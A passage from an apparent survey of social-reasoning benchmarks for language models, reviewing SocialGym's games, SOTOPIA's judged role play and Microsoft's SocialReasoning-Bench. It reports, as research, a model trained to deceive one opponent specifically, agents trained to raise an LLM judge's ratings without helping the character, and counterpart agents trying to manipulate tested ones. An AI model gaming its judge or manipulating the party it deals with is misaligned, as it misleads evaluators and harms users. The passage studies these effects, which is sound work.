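Although Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest overall rating, it comes first in three of the 18 competitive games. One is Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants carry bags past a sheriff, who either inspects each bag or lets it through. Merchants can smuggle contraband and offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B put contraband in only 2% of its bags, and as sheriff it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe.

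A bribe was a useful clue, since 85% of bribed bags contained contraband, compared with 29% of the rest. But Qwen3-1.7B also inspected 79% of the bags that came without a bribe, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Being honest and searching almost everyone is a good policy when eight of the other nine models smuggle contraband in more than 60% of their bags, but it takes no insight into any particular merchant.

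GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did worse for a different reason. They often took the bribe, which earned them slightly more gold than an inspection would have (3.96 against 3.16 on average). But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the richest player wins. In Bargaining, accepting a small gain can also lose the game. Two players repeatedly divide ten tokens, and if one rejects an offer, neither gets anything. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Outside a game, taking four tokens instead of none would usually be sensible.

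In Insider, a model can score high because it plays badly. The players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One of them, the Insider, already knows the word and steers the group without being noticed. Once the group finds the word, the others vote on who the Insider is. Qwen3-1.7B cast 75% of its votes for the Insider and GPT-5-mini 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. But Qwen3-1.7B asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word itself, which exposed the Insider. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so guessing it didn't expose the Insider.

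A single rating per game also hides differences between roles, so He and colleagues rated the two sides of each hidden-role game separately. In Resistance, three loyal players and two spies choose teams for a series of missions, and a spy on a team can secretly make its mission fail. GPT-5-mini is the best model at finding the spies but average as a spy, where its rating is 220 points lower. The two sides are about even when everyone moves at random, so the rules don't explain this gap. In Chameleon, by contrast, random play gives the minority side a 200-point advantage.

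Role ratings still depend on the opponents. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against the other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini.

### How repeatable each ranking is

Families might rank the models differently just because each has too few games. To check this, He and colleagues split each family's episodes at random into two halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation, corrected for using only half the data, is the split-half reliability, where 1 means a perfectly repeatable ranking.

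| Family | Competitive games | Split-half reliability | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The economic, normal-form and bluffing games measure something different from the overall rating, which mostly reflects the hidden-role games. If a family's ranking were just the overall ranking plus noise, the two should correlate at about the square root of the family's reliability. For economic games that would be √0.68, or 0.82, but the actual correlation is 0.04. The correlations for normal-form and bluffing games are also far below their expected values of about 0.94 and 0.95.

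A ranking can be repeatable without measuring social skill. A model that always defects, for example, will get much the same result in both halves of the data. He and colleagues added a player that chooses its moves at random. The typical model was 205 points above this player in hidden-role games but only 10 points above it in normal-form games, and two models were clearly worse than random. The small gap is partly unavoidable, since nobody can beat a random player at Rock-Paper-Scissors in the long run. It still suggests that the normal-form ranking largely reflects how models fare against each other's habits.

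### Theory of mind or general ability?

SocialGym comes closest to Campbell and Fiske's test of separateness. If hidden-role games require theory of mind, ratings in them should correlate with scores on theory-of-mind questions, and less strongly with scores on tests of general knowledge. SocialGym compares these ratings with scores on ToMBench, a collection of theory-of-mind questions, and on FANToM's two-option question about what an absent person believes. For general knowledge, it uses MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

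| | ToMBench | FANToM | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Rough 95% range | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0.37 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| Economic games | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The correlations for hidden-role games are in the right order, but they are close together and come from only ten models. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert a correlation r to

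z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.38 for ten models. ToMBench and MMLU-Pro, for example, correlate with each other at 0.83. This gives z = 1.19, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 1.93, and converting back gives a range of 0.42 to 0.96 for the correlation.

With this much uncertainty, we can't tell whether hidden-role play is more closely related to theory of mind or to general knowledge. If it were equally related to both, a gap this large would appear by chance between 30% and 50% of the time. The two are also hard to separate because ToMBench and MMLU-Pro scores have a correlation of 0.83, so a model that does well on the first usually does well on the second.

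Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B account for most of the gap. They rank third and fourth on MMLU-Pro but only sixth and seventh in hidden-role games. Without them, hidden-role ratings correlate at 0.98 with MMLU-Pro, 0.93 with ToMBench and 0.88 with FANToM. The apparent link to theory of mind may therefore reflect how one company trains its models more than what the games require.

The difference between game families is better supported. Results from hidden-role games correlate much more strongly with ToMBench than results from economic games do, and chance would produce such a difference only about 1% of the time. For FANToM the figure is about 10%, so that evidence is weak. Even the ToMBench result calls for caution, because the two economic games barely separate the models. All except GPT-5-mini are within 64 points of each other, which leaves little variation to correlate with another test.

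### Keeping a secret

In Chameleon, four of the five players, the Citizens, know a secret word from a list of 16. The fifth, the Chameleon, has to pretend to know it. Each player gives a clue about the word, then they all discuss and vote on who the Chameleon is. The Citizens want to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the Chameleon, who can still win by guessing it after being caught.

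Weak models often gave the word itself as their clue. In one game, all four Citizens played by Qwen3-1.7B gave the clue "sleet" when their word was "sleet". In Spyfall, where everyone except the spy knows a secret location, six of the ten models named the location openly in 19% to 82% of their games.

Avoiding such leaks correlates with FANToM scores at 0.85 and 0.91 in the two games, but with general knowledge at only 0.34 to 0.51. This is SocialGym's most promising evidence of a separate skill. Eight of the ten models scored below 50% on FANToM's two-option question, worse than guessing, presumably because they tended to choose what they knew themselves over what the absent person knew. A Citizen who says the secret word aloud seems to make a similar mistake by forgetting that somebody in the room doesn't know it, which may explain the correlation.

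However, the contrast is only borderline statistically. It would appear by chance about 3% to 4% of the time for Spyfall and 3% to 11% for Chameleon, depending on the comparison, and He and colleagues calculated many correlations, which makes a chance finding more likely. In Chameleon, half the models never gave the secret word as a clue, so they tie for first place on that measure.

The Chameleon measure of secret keeping also leaves out the most common leak among strong models, which is naming the secret word during the discussion. GPT-4o has a perfect score on the measure but named the word in the discussion in 96% of its games. GPT-5-mini did so in 70%, and neither model ever gave the word as a clue. In one game, the GPT-5-mini Citizens hinted at "rugby" with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. When somebody named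 the word in the discussion, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time, compared with 15% when nobody did.

These leaks happened when the models justified their suspicions by showing how well each clue fitted the word. They may have lost track of who could read their messages, or they may have prioritized a convincing argument over keeping the word secret. The rules listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, but the prompt didn't warn the Citizens that the Chameleon could read their messages. Adding that warning would help to distinguish between these two causes.

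The correlations also depend on how the outside test is scored. ConfAIde, a test of whether language models protect private information, correlated with the Spyfall measure at only 0.09 and with the Chameleon measure at −0.32. It counts a leak whenever a model names the person whose secret is at stake, and two Gemma models often did so while explaining why they were protecting that person. When He and colleagues scored only the reply that each model proposed to send, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.37.

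### Votes, and what conversation adds

He and colleagues also checked whether players voted for the right people. In Werewolves, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their villagers' votes for a werewolf, when random voting would give about 40%. The four smallest models were no better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 16%, far below it. Votes for dead players count as wrong, so Qwen3-1.7B may have lost track of who was alive, or it may have followed the werewolves' accusations.

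Voting well in one game didn't guarantee success in the others. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o had a reliable advantage over chance in every hidden-role game.

The researchers replayed Werewolves on the same deals without the discussion phase to find out how much of this depends on conversation. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games, down from 96% with discussion. Across all models, the Seer, who has the same power as the detective in Secret Mafia, still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. But the Seer could no longer tell anyone what it had learned, and the other villagers' voting accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, almost exactly chance.

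Removing the discussion also removes a chance to reason in writing before voting, so a third version replaced each discussion turn with a private reasoning turn. GPT-5-mini's villagers did no better, winning 22%. The difference clearly came from what the players told each other. This control is one of the best in any of the benchmarks because it changes only who can read what the players write, and keeps the roles, votes and winning conditions the same.

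Removing discussion from Werewolves shrank the gap between the first and last models from 725 points to 232, but barely changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.91). Models that are better at talking also seem to be better at the rest of the game.

### Notes that helped in one game

If hidden-role games share a skill, learning to play one should help with another. He and colleagues tested this with a method called SPARTAN. A model plays ten games against itself, reads the transcripts and writes a strategy guide of over a thousand words, which it reads before playing again.

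Notes from the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by 51 points on average, with a 95% interval of 16 to 90. Most of the gain came from Werewolves, where its win rate as the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%. Notes from other hidden-role games lowered its rating by 13 points, and notes from all the games together lowered it by 25, but both intervals included zero. For Qwen3-32B, notes from other games lowered the rating by 45 points.

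An earlier draft, *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (June 2026), found that notes from one game usually helped the weaker side in another, typically by about 7 percentage points. But each result came from only 30 games, with a margin of error of about 18 points, and the draft didn't compare the notes with other advice of similar length. The later version used 60 games for each side of each game and included such comparisons. The minority side still seemed to gain from other games' notes, but the gain was uncertain and losses on the majority side offset it.

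Written advice may be a poor way to pass on a skill. In one of the comparison methods, GPT-5-mini wrote a guide from the rules alone and advised spies in Resistance to fail every mission they were on together. This exposed both spies, and they won 2% of their games.

In a follow-up, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model instead. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate winning players in Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, then learned from its own wins and losses. Against Gemma3-27B, its win rate rose from 33% to 81% in those three games, and from 39% to 54% in Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which it had not been trained on.

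The researchers got the 54% by choosing the point in training at which the model did best on the unpractised games. With more training it fell to 45%, and a second run had dropped to 38% by the same point. Ten lighter runs, which the researchers didn't select this way, averaged 46%. Some of the skill seems to carry over to unpractised games, but less than the 54% suggests.

Training a model also tests whether social skills are separate, without relying on a comparison of ten models. After practising hidden-role games, the model improved at them, but its ratings in normal-form, bluffing and social-strategy games didn't change significantly. Hidden-role and bluffing games both reward deception, so the model may have learned tactics specific to hidden-role games rather than a general ability to deceive.

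Results against a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, support the same conclusion. When the model played the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, its win rate rose from 41% after imitation to 57% after the full training. On the hidden side, its win rate stayed at 37.5% against Qwen but rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma3-27B, so the model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma specifically.

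### Would a judge have said the same?

The rules of each game determine SocialGym's results, so nobody has to judge whether a player behaved well. To test whether an LLM judge would agree with these results, He and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B read every game and score each player on the seven scales of SOTOPIA, a benchmark of open-ended role play. When two players in a competitive game had different results, the judge scored the more successful one higher 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Across the ten models, the judge's average scores correlated with Elo at 0.98.

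Some of this agreement is built in, because one of the seven scales measures whether the player achieved its goal. Without that scale, agreement falls to 81.0% and the correlation to 0.95. But the transcripts also show who won, which may have raised the judge's ratings of the winner's believability or knowledge. A simple check would be to cut each transcript off before the result. If agreement then dropped to near 50%, the judge had mostly been basing its ratings on who won.

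## SOTOPIA and SocialReasoning-Bench: testing the skills together

SocialGym's games have rules that determine who did well, but most social situations don't. Someone selling a phone or arranging a meeting may have to work out what the other person wants, keep something private, argue convincingly and stay polite, all in one conversation. Some benchmarks put an agent in a situation like this and score how it went, without trying to separate the skills.

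### Characters with private goals

In *SOTOPIA*, the best-known example, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked and corrected them by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Both characters in a scenario read the same description of the situation, but each also has a private goal. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. Each scenario is used with five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

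The two agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, describe a physical action, do nothing or leave. After at most 20 turns, a judge scores each agent on seven scales.

| Scale | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
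| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The overall score is the average of all seven scales, according to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up about training agents. Agents rarely lose many points for secrets or rule-breaking, so the average mostly reflects goal completion and believability. When people judged GPT-4's conversations, those two scales accounted for 14.9 of its 19.7 points. A model could therefore raise its overall score considerably just by sounding more natural.

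### A phone for sale

In one scenario, Zane, a graphic designer, is selling a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. His private target is $610. Giselle, an art student, wants to pay $454. Each gets a bonus for beating their own target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

In one episode, a person played Giselle and pointed out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane came down to $620 and mentioned this was slightly above his target. Giselle then offered $400, arguing that nobody could be sure the phone was really new. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly its target of $454, which left it no room to compromise, so it paid more than that.

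Several skills affect the price here. Opening below the target takes planning, and the warranty argument is persuasion. Zane fails to keep a secret when he mentions his target, and a buyer has to infer from this how low he might go. If GPT-4 gets a low score as Giselle, we can't tell which of these skills it lacked.

The score is also partly a matter of opinion. The two targets don't overlap, so at most one character can reach theirs. If they agree on $500, the judge has to decide how many points out of ten Giselle deserves, and the instructions describe only the two ends of the scale. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, use a formula for sales based on the same collection of Craigslist adverts. They score a buyer by where the price falls between the listing price and the buyer's target, so Giselle would get

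(650 − 500) / (650 − 454) = 0.77,

and Zane would get the remaining 0.23. The formula is consistent, but it would give Giselle the same score if they had lied or insulted Zane to get the price down. A judge who reads the conversation can take that into account.

### Human and GPT-4 judges

Zhou and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to judge the episodes because human raters needed 10 to 15 minutes for each one. To check GPT-4's judgments, they gave it and human raters the same instructions and compared their scores on about 200 episodes. The human raters didn't know whether a person or a model was playing each character. The table shows the correlations.

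| Scale | When a model played the character | When a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not reported |

GPT-4's scores were a reasonable substitute for human scores on goal completion, but much less so on most of the other scales. The low correlation for secrets may be partly because characters seldom revealed them, which would leave little variation in the scores. But GPT-4 also missed real failures, often giving much higher scores than people did when people gave low scores for revealing a secret or breaking a rule.

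People also disagreed with each other. Their agreement on believability was only 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers grouped the scores into five bands. With so little agreement among people, no judge could closely match human opinion on believability.

Compared with human raters, GPT-4 overrated some models more than others. It gave Llama 2, an open model, an average of 8.10 for believability, while people gave it 4.28. GPT-4 gave its own conversations 9.28, while people gave them 7.63. The gap between the two models was 3.35 points in people's ratings but only 1.18 in GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because the two sets of averages cover different episodes, but it suggests that GPT-4 rated a weak model much closer to a strong one than people did.

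These figures don't suggest that GPT-4 favours its own answers when judging, since it was more generous to Llama 2 than to itself. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, tested for this bias in its multi-turn tasks by changing the model that played the user and judged the result. Claude Opus 4.6 led by 2.6 points when a Claude model did both jobs, by the same 2.6 points with GPT-5.4, and by 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence against favouritism in this case, but it covers only one model family.

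Training an agent to get high ratings from a judge causes a more serious problem. *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's ratings to choose conversations for training a 7-billion-parameter model, and reports that the model then matched a GPT-4-based agent at completing social goals. But it also found that language-model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction. The small model had presumably learned some things that raise the judge's ratings without helping the character.

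This matters because researchers often use SOTOPIA to test new training methods. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) names three earlier works that relied only on SOTOPIA and its hard subset. He and colleagues found that a SOTOPIA-style judge's scores closely matched the results of their games, which is reassuring, but most of the models they tested hadn't been trained to raise a judge's scores.

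### Scores since 2023

In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 out of 10 for goal completion, followed by GPT-3.5 with 6.45, Llama 2 with 5.38 and MPT, another open model, with 4.10. Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on 20 difficult tasks. GPT-4 scored 4.85 when paired with a person, and people scored 5.95 when paired with GPT-4. The researchers had picked these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4, which gave people an advantage, so the result doesn't show how the two compare in general.

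Some of GPT-4's lost points may not reflect poor social skill. When two characters had to agree on what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted. Holding out is better for the goal score, but many people would prefer a companion who compromises.

Newer models score much higher. In *SocialRL* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99 for goal completion on the hard tasks. We can't compare this directly with GPT-4's 4.85, because the partners and the set of tasks both changed. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports that the hard subset now has 70 tasks and describes them as having more complex conflicts between goals.

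GPT-5.5's score also depended heavily on its partner. It averaged 8.77 with the small model Qwen3-8B and 6.95 with another copy of itself. On a second set of tasks, named after SOTOPIA-π, it did better with its copy, achieving 78.9% of its goals compared with 64.9% with Qwen3-8B.

The likely explanation is that a capable partner makes a task harder when goals conflict and easier when they don't. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues saw GPT-4 fail at a cooperative task, finding a mutual friend, because Llama 2 kept ignoring its questions.

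### Checking the plan as well as the conversation

A conversation can sound successful and still end in a bad plan. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Maya, who asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo warmly offers to take over, but Maya can present and only wanted him to look at her slides.

Kang and colleagues adapted SOTOPIA's situations into 180 scenarios where a program can check the result. After talking, both agents separately write down what they agreed on. The program checks that the two records match and satisfy both people's private conditions. An LLM judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, so Leo can't promise to take over and then record that Maya will present. Each scenario comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend. No plan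 is right in both versions, so an agent that always makes the same offer will fail at least one.

The table shows four of the thirteen models, all with Qwen3-8B as their partner. An LLM separately rated goal completion in the same way as in SOTOPIA.

| Model | Goal completion (out of 10) | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |
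| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |

Every model except Qwen3-8B itself scored between 9.12 and 9.75 for goal completion, so the ratings barely separate them, but the checks do. Of the conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more, 36% failed at least one check.

Not all of these failures are the judge's mistakes, since the weak partner may have written down the wrong plan. The same LLM judge supplied both the rating and the second check. GPT-5.6 Luna failed the program's check on 26% of tasks and failed only the judge's check on another 22%. In many of those cases, the judge apparently found a specific fault when asked to look for one, but still rated the conversation highly overall. Asking narrower questions may therefore improve LLM judging as much as using a better judge would.

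The second check is itself uncertain. Two experts who reviewed 48 conversations agreed with the judge about 82% of the time. A different judge, Kimi K3, agreed with the first judge on 90% of 240 cases and was more lenient in the rest.

### Acting for a user

SOTOPIA's agents play invented characters. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), the agent schedules a meeting or buys a product on behalf of a user, dealing with another agent whose interests are opposed to the user's.

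In the calendar tasks, the agent knows how much its user likes each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other agent has the reverse preferences and opens by asking for a time when the user is busy. At least three slots are free for both. In the marketplace tasks, the buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller has a secret minimum below it. The seller opens above the buyer's maximum, so accepting the first offer is always a bad deal.

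Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has two main measures. *Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent obtains for its user. Hua and colleagues, who adapted both tasks for training, write the calendar version as

outcome = (v_deal − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v_deal is the value of the agreed slot to the user, and v_min and v_max are the values of the worst and best slots that both sides have free. In the marketplace, the score is 1 if the buyer pays the seller's minimum and 0 if it pays its own maximum.

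*Due diligence* measures how carefully the agent acted. At each decision, a program works out what a reasonable agent would do, such as looking up the relevant information, opening with the user's favourite option, or conceding only when better options have run out. The score is the share of decisions in which the tested agent did the same.

Suppose both calendars are free at 11:00, 14:00 and 16:00, which the user values at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The other agent asks for 9:00. A careless agent asks if there is anything later without checking the calendar. The other agent happens to suggest 11:00, and the careless agent accepts. Its outcome score is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1, the best possible. But accepting 11:00 was the only one of its three decisions that a reasonable agent would have made, so its due diligence is 0.33.

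A careful agent checks the calendar, proposes 11:00, turns down 16:00 and settles for 14:00. Its due diligence score is 1, but its outcome score is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.25. The careless agent looks better if we judge only by the outcome of this one meeting. But if the other side suggested 11:00 only one time in five and otherwise offered 16:00, the careless agent's outcome score would average 0.2 over many meetings.

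Testing an agent on a large number of tasks would expose this kind of luck without a second measure. But if the other side is unusually generous in every task, a careless agent will keep doing well until somebody uses it against a tougher opponent. Measuring due diligence is most useful as a warning about that.

Microsoft sorts each task into one of four groups, with 0.5 as the dividing line on both measures.

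| | Outcome of 0.5 or more | Outcome below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence of 0.5 or more | Robust | Ineffective |
| Due diligence below 0.5 | Lucky | Negligent |

### Finished tasks and poor deals

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each with Gemini 3 Flash as the counterpart. The four models nearly always booked the meeting or bought the product. But in the marketplace, all four had outcome scores at or near zero, meaning they paid at or close to the highest price their users would accept.

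GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they mostly did what the reasonable agent would do but still got a bad price. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and push for the best result raised its average outcome by 0.12 in the marketplace tasks and 0.21 in the calendar tasks. The same instructions had little effect on GPT-4.1.

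The calendar results were better but are harder to interpret. Microsoft reports that outcomes averaged below the midpoint, but also that Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of tasks. If 90% of its outcomes were at least 0.5, its average must have been at least 0.45. Both statements can be true of Gemini only if nearly all of its meetings scored very close to 0.5, or if the figures come from different prompts.

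Some of the other agents tried to manipulate the tested one. In the calendar tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to deal with them, and outcomes for the other three models fell substantially. In the marketplace, manipulation made little difference, but scores were already near zero and had almost no room to fall.

The marketplace scores may reflect the setup more than the models' ability to bargain. Gemini 3 Flash was the seller in every game, and it took nearly all the value even when the buyer was the same model. Perhaps making the first offer gave the seller a large advantage. Letting the buyer make the first offer in half the games would test this.

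Later results also suggest that the setup matters. In August 2026, Hua and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, which had scored close to zero in May, scored 0.80 in their version of the marketplace. GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. Most of the change in GPT-4.1's score must come from differences in the opponents, the prompts or the rest of the setup, so the first result isn't enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 is bad at haggling.

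A high outcome score isn't always desirable either. Because the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, every gain for the user is a loss for the other side. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard for a meeting time could damage a relationship with a senior executive. SOTOPIA at least scores the effect on relationships. *CalBench* (2026) avoids the problem by treating scheduling as cooperation, and measures how much disruption the agents cause compared with the best possible schedule.

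### What whole situations can and can't diagnose

The simplest argument for testing whole situations is that they resemble what people use agents for. Someone who wants an agent to buy a car cares how much it will pay, and a high score on false-belief stories is at best indirect evidence about that.

Skills may also matter only in combination. Hua and colleagues measured how well a small model with 4 billion parameters could infer what the other side wants and predict what it will do next, which are two parts of theory of mind. Trained versions of the model that made better predictions tended to get better deals, but those that inferred preferences better did not. An agent may know that a seller is desperate and still not foresee that he will accept $400. Testing only how well the model infers preferences would not have shown this.

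Telling the untrained model to infer and predict before each move lowered its average score in four negotiation games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of that reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the moves alone. So the reasoning helped once the model could combine it with the rest of the negotiation.

The main argument against this design is that a failure doesn't show which skill was missing. Measuring due diligence partly solves this problem. All four models got poor prices in Microsoft's marketplace, but GPT-4.1 seems to need to learn the basic steps of a negotiation, while the other three already follow most of them and need something else.

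It isn't clear what that something is. Microsoft calls it a gap in capability, but the reasonable agent's strategy might be a poor one against this seller. Having the program that defines reasonable behaviour play the buyer would test this. If it also paid close to its maximum, the models' high due diligence would not be evidence of good bargaining.

Due diligence also combines several behaviours in one number, so recording them separately would be more informative. Hua and colleagues did this for their small model in the marketplace. Before training, its first offer averaged 96% of its maximum price, and in 62% of games its opening message revealed that maximum or its budget. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed its limit, and its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84. These measurements show two faults, high opening offers and leaked limits, but not how much each lowered the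 score, because training fixed both at once. Hiding the leaked limits from the seller while leaving the offers unchanged would separate their effects.

*BazaarBench* (2026) extends this kind of record to a simulated marketplace of 100 agents over 30 days. It logs their messages, actions and transactions so that researchers can link a safety failure to the deals it affected. The benchmark tests a model by giving it control of 20 agents and leaving the other 80 unchanged.

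Changing the situation can also help locate a failure. Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without conversation, and with the private facts hidden or revealed.

| Workable, matching plans | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts hidden | 10.4% | 60.4% |
| Private facts revealed | 41.7% | 72.9% |

Being able to talk clearly helped the agents, even when they already had all the facts. But with all the facts and the ability to talk, they still failed 27% of the time, so failing to ask the right question was only part of their problem. Each figure comes from 48 tasks, too few to estimate the size of that part precisely.

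Hua and colleagues also checked whether training on one task helps with another, as He and colleagues did with SocialGym's games. Microsoft's two kinds of task both come under "social reasoning", but training on one did not help the model with the other. Training in the marketplace changed its calendar score from 0.30 to 0.27, and training on calendars left its marketplace score at 0.17. But training on Craigslist sales raised the marketplace score to 0.49. The model seems to have learned how to haggle over a price, which is a narrower skill than the benchmark's name suggests.

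## Where the benchmarks agree, where they differ, and why one skill is hard to isolate

The table below compares the main benchmarks. It lists a partner only if the tested agent interacts with someone during the test, so benchmarks that consist only of questions about other people have none.

| Benchmark | Skill | Partner | Score | Control | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialAI | Multimodality, theory of mind, pragmatic frames | Scripted | Whole tasks solved | An agent that can't perceive the characters; rooms without the liar or with marked coins | Tasks so hard that agents never find the reward |
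| The SocialAI School | Following pointing, learning a partner's role, and others | Scripted | Tasks solved | The same task without a peer | Habits from the practice rooms |
| MuMA-ToM | Inferring beliefs and social goals | None | Multiple-choice answers | A correct list of actions instead of the video | Shortcuts in the questions |
| FANToM | Tracking who knows what | None | Whole sets of linked questions | The same question in several formats | Earlier training on the test |
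| Decrypto | Theory of mind | Language models, or recorded hints from people | Turns survived; predicted guesses | Players that use a table of word similarities | Partners who associate words alike |
| MindGames | Opponent modelling, trust, cooperation, deception | Other teams' agents | TrueSkill | A count of illegal moves; later, fixed opponents | Illegal moves |
| SocialGym | Several per game | Language models | Elo | A random player; private reasoning instead of discussion | General ability |
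| SOTOPIA | Social intelligence as a whole | A language model or a person | An LLM judge's ratings | Ratings by people | The judge's leniency |
| SocialReasoning-Bench | Acting for a user | A language model with opposed interests | Value obtained and care taken | A program that defines reasonable moves | The opponent and the setup |

Most of the benchmarks include theory of mind in some form, and all of them compare the raw score with something else. But each benchmark tests its skill with a different partner and scores it differently. If a model does well on FANToM and badly at Decrypto, it may be poor at applying what it knows about other people, or it may associate words differently from its partner. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right.

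### Every social task needs other abilities

An agent that works out what somebody else knows also has to perceive the scene, understand language, remember what happened and follow the rules. Weakness in any one of these five abilities can make it fail. Suppose each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent will succeed 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Perfecting either its memory or its theory of mind would raise its score to the same 66%.

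Designers try to remove the non-social demands, but it's hard to do this without changing the social part too. For example, marking the coins that a thief can see makes them easier to count, but it also shows the agent what the thief sees.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing only the social part. It adapted the Director Task, which psychologists use to study perspective taking. A picture shows three blocks on a table, with a "director" on the far side and a partition that hides one block from him. He asks for the largest block. If the partition hides that one, he must mean the medium one.

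Nine models were right 71% of the time about which blocks the director could see. When they had to choose which block to move, they were right only 12% of the time and usually picked the one hidden from the director. When the researchers removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table, all seven models they retested chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12, so the models could see the blocks and follow the instruction.

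But a model can pass these controls by always choosing the largest or smallest block in the picture, as most of the models were already doing. In the original task, the model has to exclude one block and compare the rest. A stricter control would keep that step and remove the director's viewpoint, for instance by gluing one block to the table and asking for the largest block that can be moved. A model that still chose the glued block would have trouble excluding a block rather than taking the director's perspective.

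### Scripted peers and live opponents

A scripted peer behaves the same way for every agent, which gives the researcher control. But with enough practice, an agent can learn to use the peer's behavior as a cue without considering what the peer sees or believes. Researchers can detect this by sometimes giving the peer a false belief. For example, if someone moves an apple from one box to another while the peer's back is turned, the peer will point to the original box. The agent will go to the wrong box if it simply follows the pointing instead of keeping track of what the peer saw.

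Live opponents are harder to learn in this way, but they make every score relative. If all the models in a tournament improve equally at lying and at spotting lies, their ratings may not change. A model's rating as a detective can fall because its opponents have learned to lie better. Freezing the opponents, as the MindGames organisers did, avoids this but brings back the weakness of scripted peers.

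### Several measures from the same games

Researchers can also use one set of games and extract a separate measure of each skill from the record. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, did this in April 2026 with eight language models, ranging from Mistral Small to GPT-5. The models played 928 games of five kinds, with two to five players:

- In Coalition, players decide who will form a group and how to divide its earnings.
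- In Scheduler, they must agree on one option, although each prefers a different one.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, they share a resource that runs out if they take too much.
- In Survivor, they shoot at each other until one is left.
- In HUPI, the winner is whoever names the highest number that nobody else has named.

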